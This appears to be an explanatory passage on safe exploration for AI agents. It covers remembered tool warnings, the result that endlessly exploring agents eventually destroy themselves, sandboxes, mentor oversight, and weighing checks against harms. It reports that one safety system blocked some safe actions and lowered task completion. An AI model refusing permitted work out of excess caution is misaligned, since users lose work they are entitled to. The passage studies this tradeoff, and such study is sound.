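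These networks store what they learn in their weights, so they forget differently from an agent that reads notes. But a note-reading agent can also lose a warning, for example when a developer deletes old notes to make it less cautious. So although Denrell and March found that poorer recall reduces the hot stove effect, that is not a good reason to let warnings fade where an accident would be irreversible.

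An agent that permanently remembers dangers may also keep mistaken warnings. Lipton and colleagues prove that the fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε, where λ is the size of the penalty and ε is how often the best possible behaviour would enter situations marked as dangerous. With a penalty of 0.5 and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 0.005 if the best behaviour enters such situations 1% of the time. But if one unlucky accident leads the model to mark a safe and useful situation as dangerous, the best behaviour might enter it half the time, and the loss could be as high as 0.25. The guarantee therefore keeps the loss from excessive caution small only if the warnings are mostly right.

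Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that very thorough exploration eventually leads to disaster. They consider agents with a guarantee that, in any environment a computer could simulate, they will eventually act as well as possible from wherever they find themselves. The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent stops trying some action. In one possible environment, everything so far would have looked the same, but one more try would have brought the highest reward for ever.
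2. An agent with the guarantee can't rule out that environment, so it must try every action again and again without end. This includes any series of actions that might destroy it.
3. If each such attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving them all is zero.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself, which the paper calls being incapacitated. The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever.

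The theorem is about agents that never stop exploring, so it isn't an argument against a few retries. If each try has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, five tries carry a total risk of about 5%, while 500 tries carry a risk of about 99%. The theorem does rule out a guarantee of finding every good option in a world where some mistakes are final. A developer who wants the agent to survive has to accept that it will sometimes avoid good options.

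The paper also gives an example, similar to a broken tool that someone may repair, in which giving up is rational. One action always earns 0.5. Another earns 0 until some unknown time, which may never come, and 1 from then on. At the start, the second action has a 25% chance of already working, so it is worth trying. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever work is below 1%. The agent should then never try it again, even though it could still start working at step 150.

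### Safer ways to get the missing information

An agent can sometimes learn about a tool without risking a real task. In the invented case, one real retry loses 0.117 on the current task and gains an average of 0.017 on each later task. A practice run without that loss would be worth making even if only one task followed. Enough practice runs to reveal the tool's exact success rate would raise the average gain to 0.055 per later task, more than three times the gain from one try.

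Agents can practice this way in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of the system in which mistakes have no outside effects. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tests agents that explore a simulated environment before doing the task. Exploring first consistently improved results once the models were trained to explore. But a sandbox may leave out whatever caused the original failure. If the direct deployment tool failed because of a fault on the real network, 20 successes on a simulated network reveal little about how often the fault occurs.

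A preview, which lists the changes a command would make without making them, has a similar limit. It can show that a command would overwrite the wrong folder, but not that the connection will drop halfway through.

Records from other agents that use the tool on real tasks don't have this problem. If another agent's log shows that the new tool worked on eight of ten similar tasks, adding those results to the agent's own failure raises the expected success rate from 33% to 69%, with no new risk. But if all the agents share a memory, they may all read the same warning and avoid the tool, so none of them produces these records. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) describes a way to produce them on purpose. A much smaller neural network acts as a "scout", quickly exploring a simplified version of the task for the language model.

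Human approval can prevent a dangerous retry, but the agent learns something new about the tool only if the person approves and the agent tries it again. The agent also has to ask for approval, and an agent that is following a warning has no reason to ask. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent that is more likely to let a mentor, who might be a human, choose the action when the agent expects to learn a lot from exploring. They prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert but must avoid disasters.

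They also give a reason for letting a person act rather than just approve what the agent proposes. A person might never take a long, dangerous series of actions, simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. An engineer who deploys a website with the direct tool while the agent watches relies on habits that may be safer than their judgement of an unfamiliar plan.

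Another option is to retry only where the agent can undo a failure. Cohen and colleagues list methods that allow an action only if the agent will probably be able to return to its current state. Unlike sandbox trials, these retries test the tool under real conditions. But success on easy, reversible tasks may not carry over to the difficult ones where the agent most needs the tool.

### Weighing the stakes before acting on a memory

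Before acting on a memory, an agent can weigh the resources a check uses against the harm of a mistake. The earlier description of this tradeoff assumed that checks always give the right answer. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang and colleagues give a more general result that allows for checks that can be wrong.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's memory of a delivery address is out of date. The agent can check the address, but the check gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and costs 0.1. Not sending the parcel costs 1. The best decision depends on the loss if the parcel goes to the wrong address:

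- If the loss is below 3.1, the agent should send the parcel without checking.
- If it is between 3.1 and 72, the agent should check, and send the parcel only if the check confirms the address.
- If it is above 72, the agent should decline without checking.

When the possible loss is large enough, checking the address isn't worthwhile, because an address that passes the check still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong. That is too much risk, so the decision would be the same whatever the check showed. Similarly, a sandbox test of a dangerous tool is useful only if a successful run could make a real retry acceptable. Otherwise, to justify the retry, the developer would need a more reliable test or a way to make failure less harmful.

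In one test of their system, Wang and colleagues varied only the size of the possible loss, keeping the memory and the action the same. The system checked 0% of cases when the loss was small, 15.8% when it was medium and 62.8% when it was large. In the large-loss cases, it never took a harmful action, while a version that ignored the size of the loss took one 64.2% of the time.

The system can still be too cautious. It let every safe action go ahead in the main test, but only 70.5% of them when the researchers applied its decision rule to a different set of simulated apps. Compared with no checks, it cut the share of episodes with a harmful action from 19.5% to 10.0%, but task completion also fell, from 35.5% to 28.0%. The system also depends on someone stating how bad each kind of failure would be, and the researchers caution that its measurements leave out harms such as reputational damage.

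Since the system checks only actions that an agent proposes, a developer could add a program that occasionally proposes a retry, choosing a task where failure would do little harm and be easy to undo. The deployment agent, for example, might use the direct tool once a month to publish a test page with no connection to the customer database. The program would have to record each result next to the old warning, so that the agent reads both the next time it chooses a tool.
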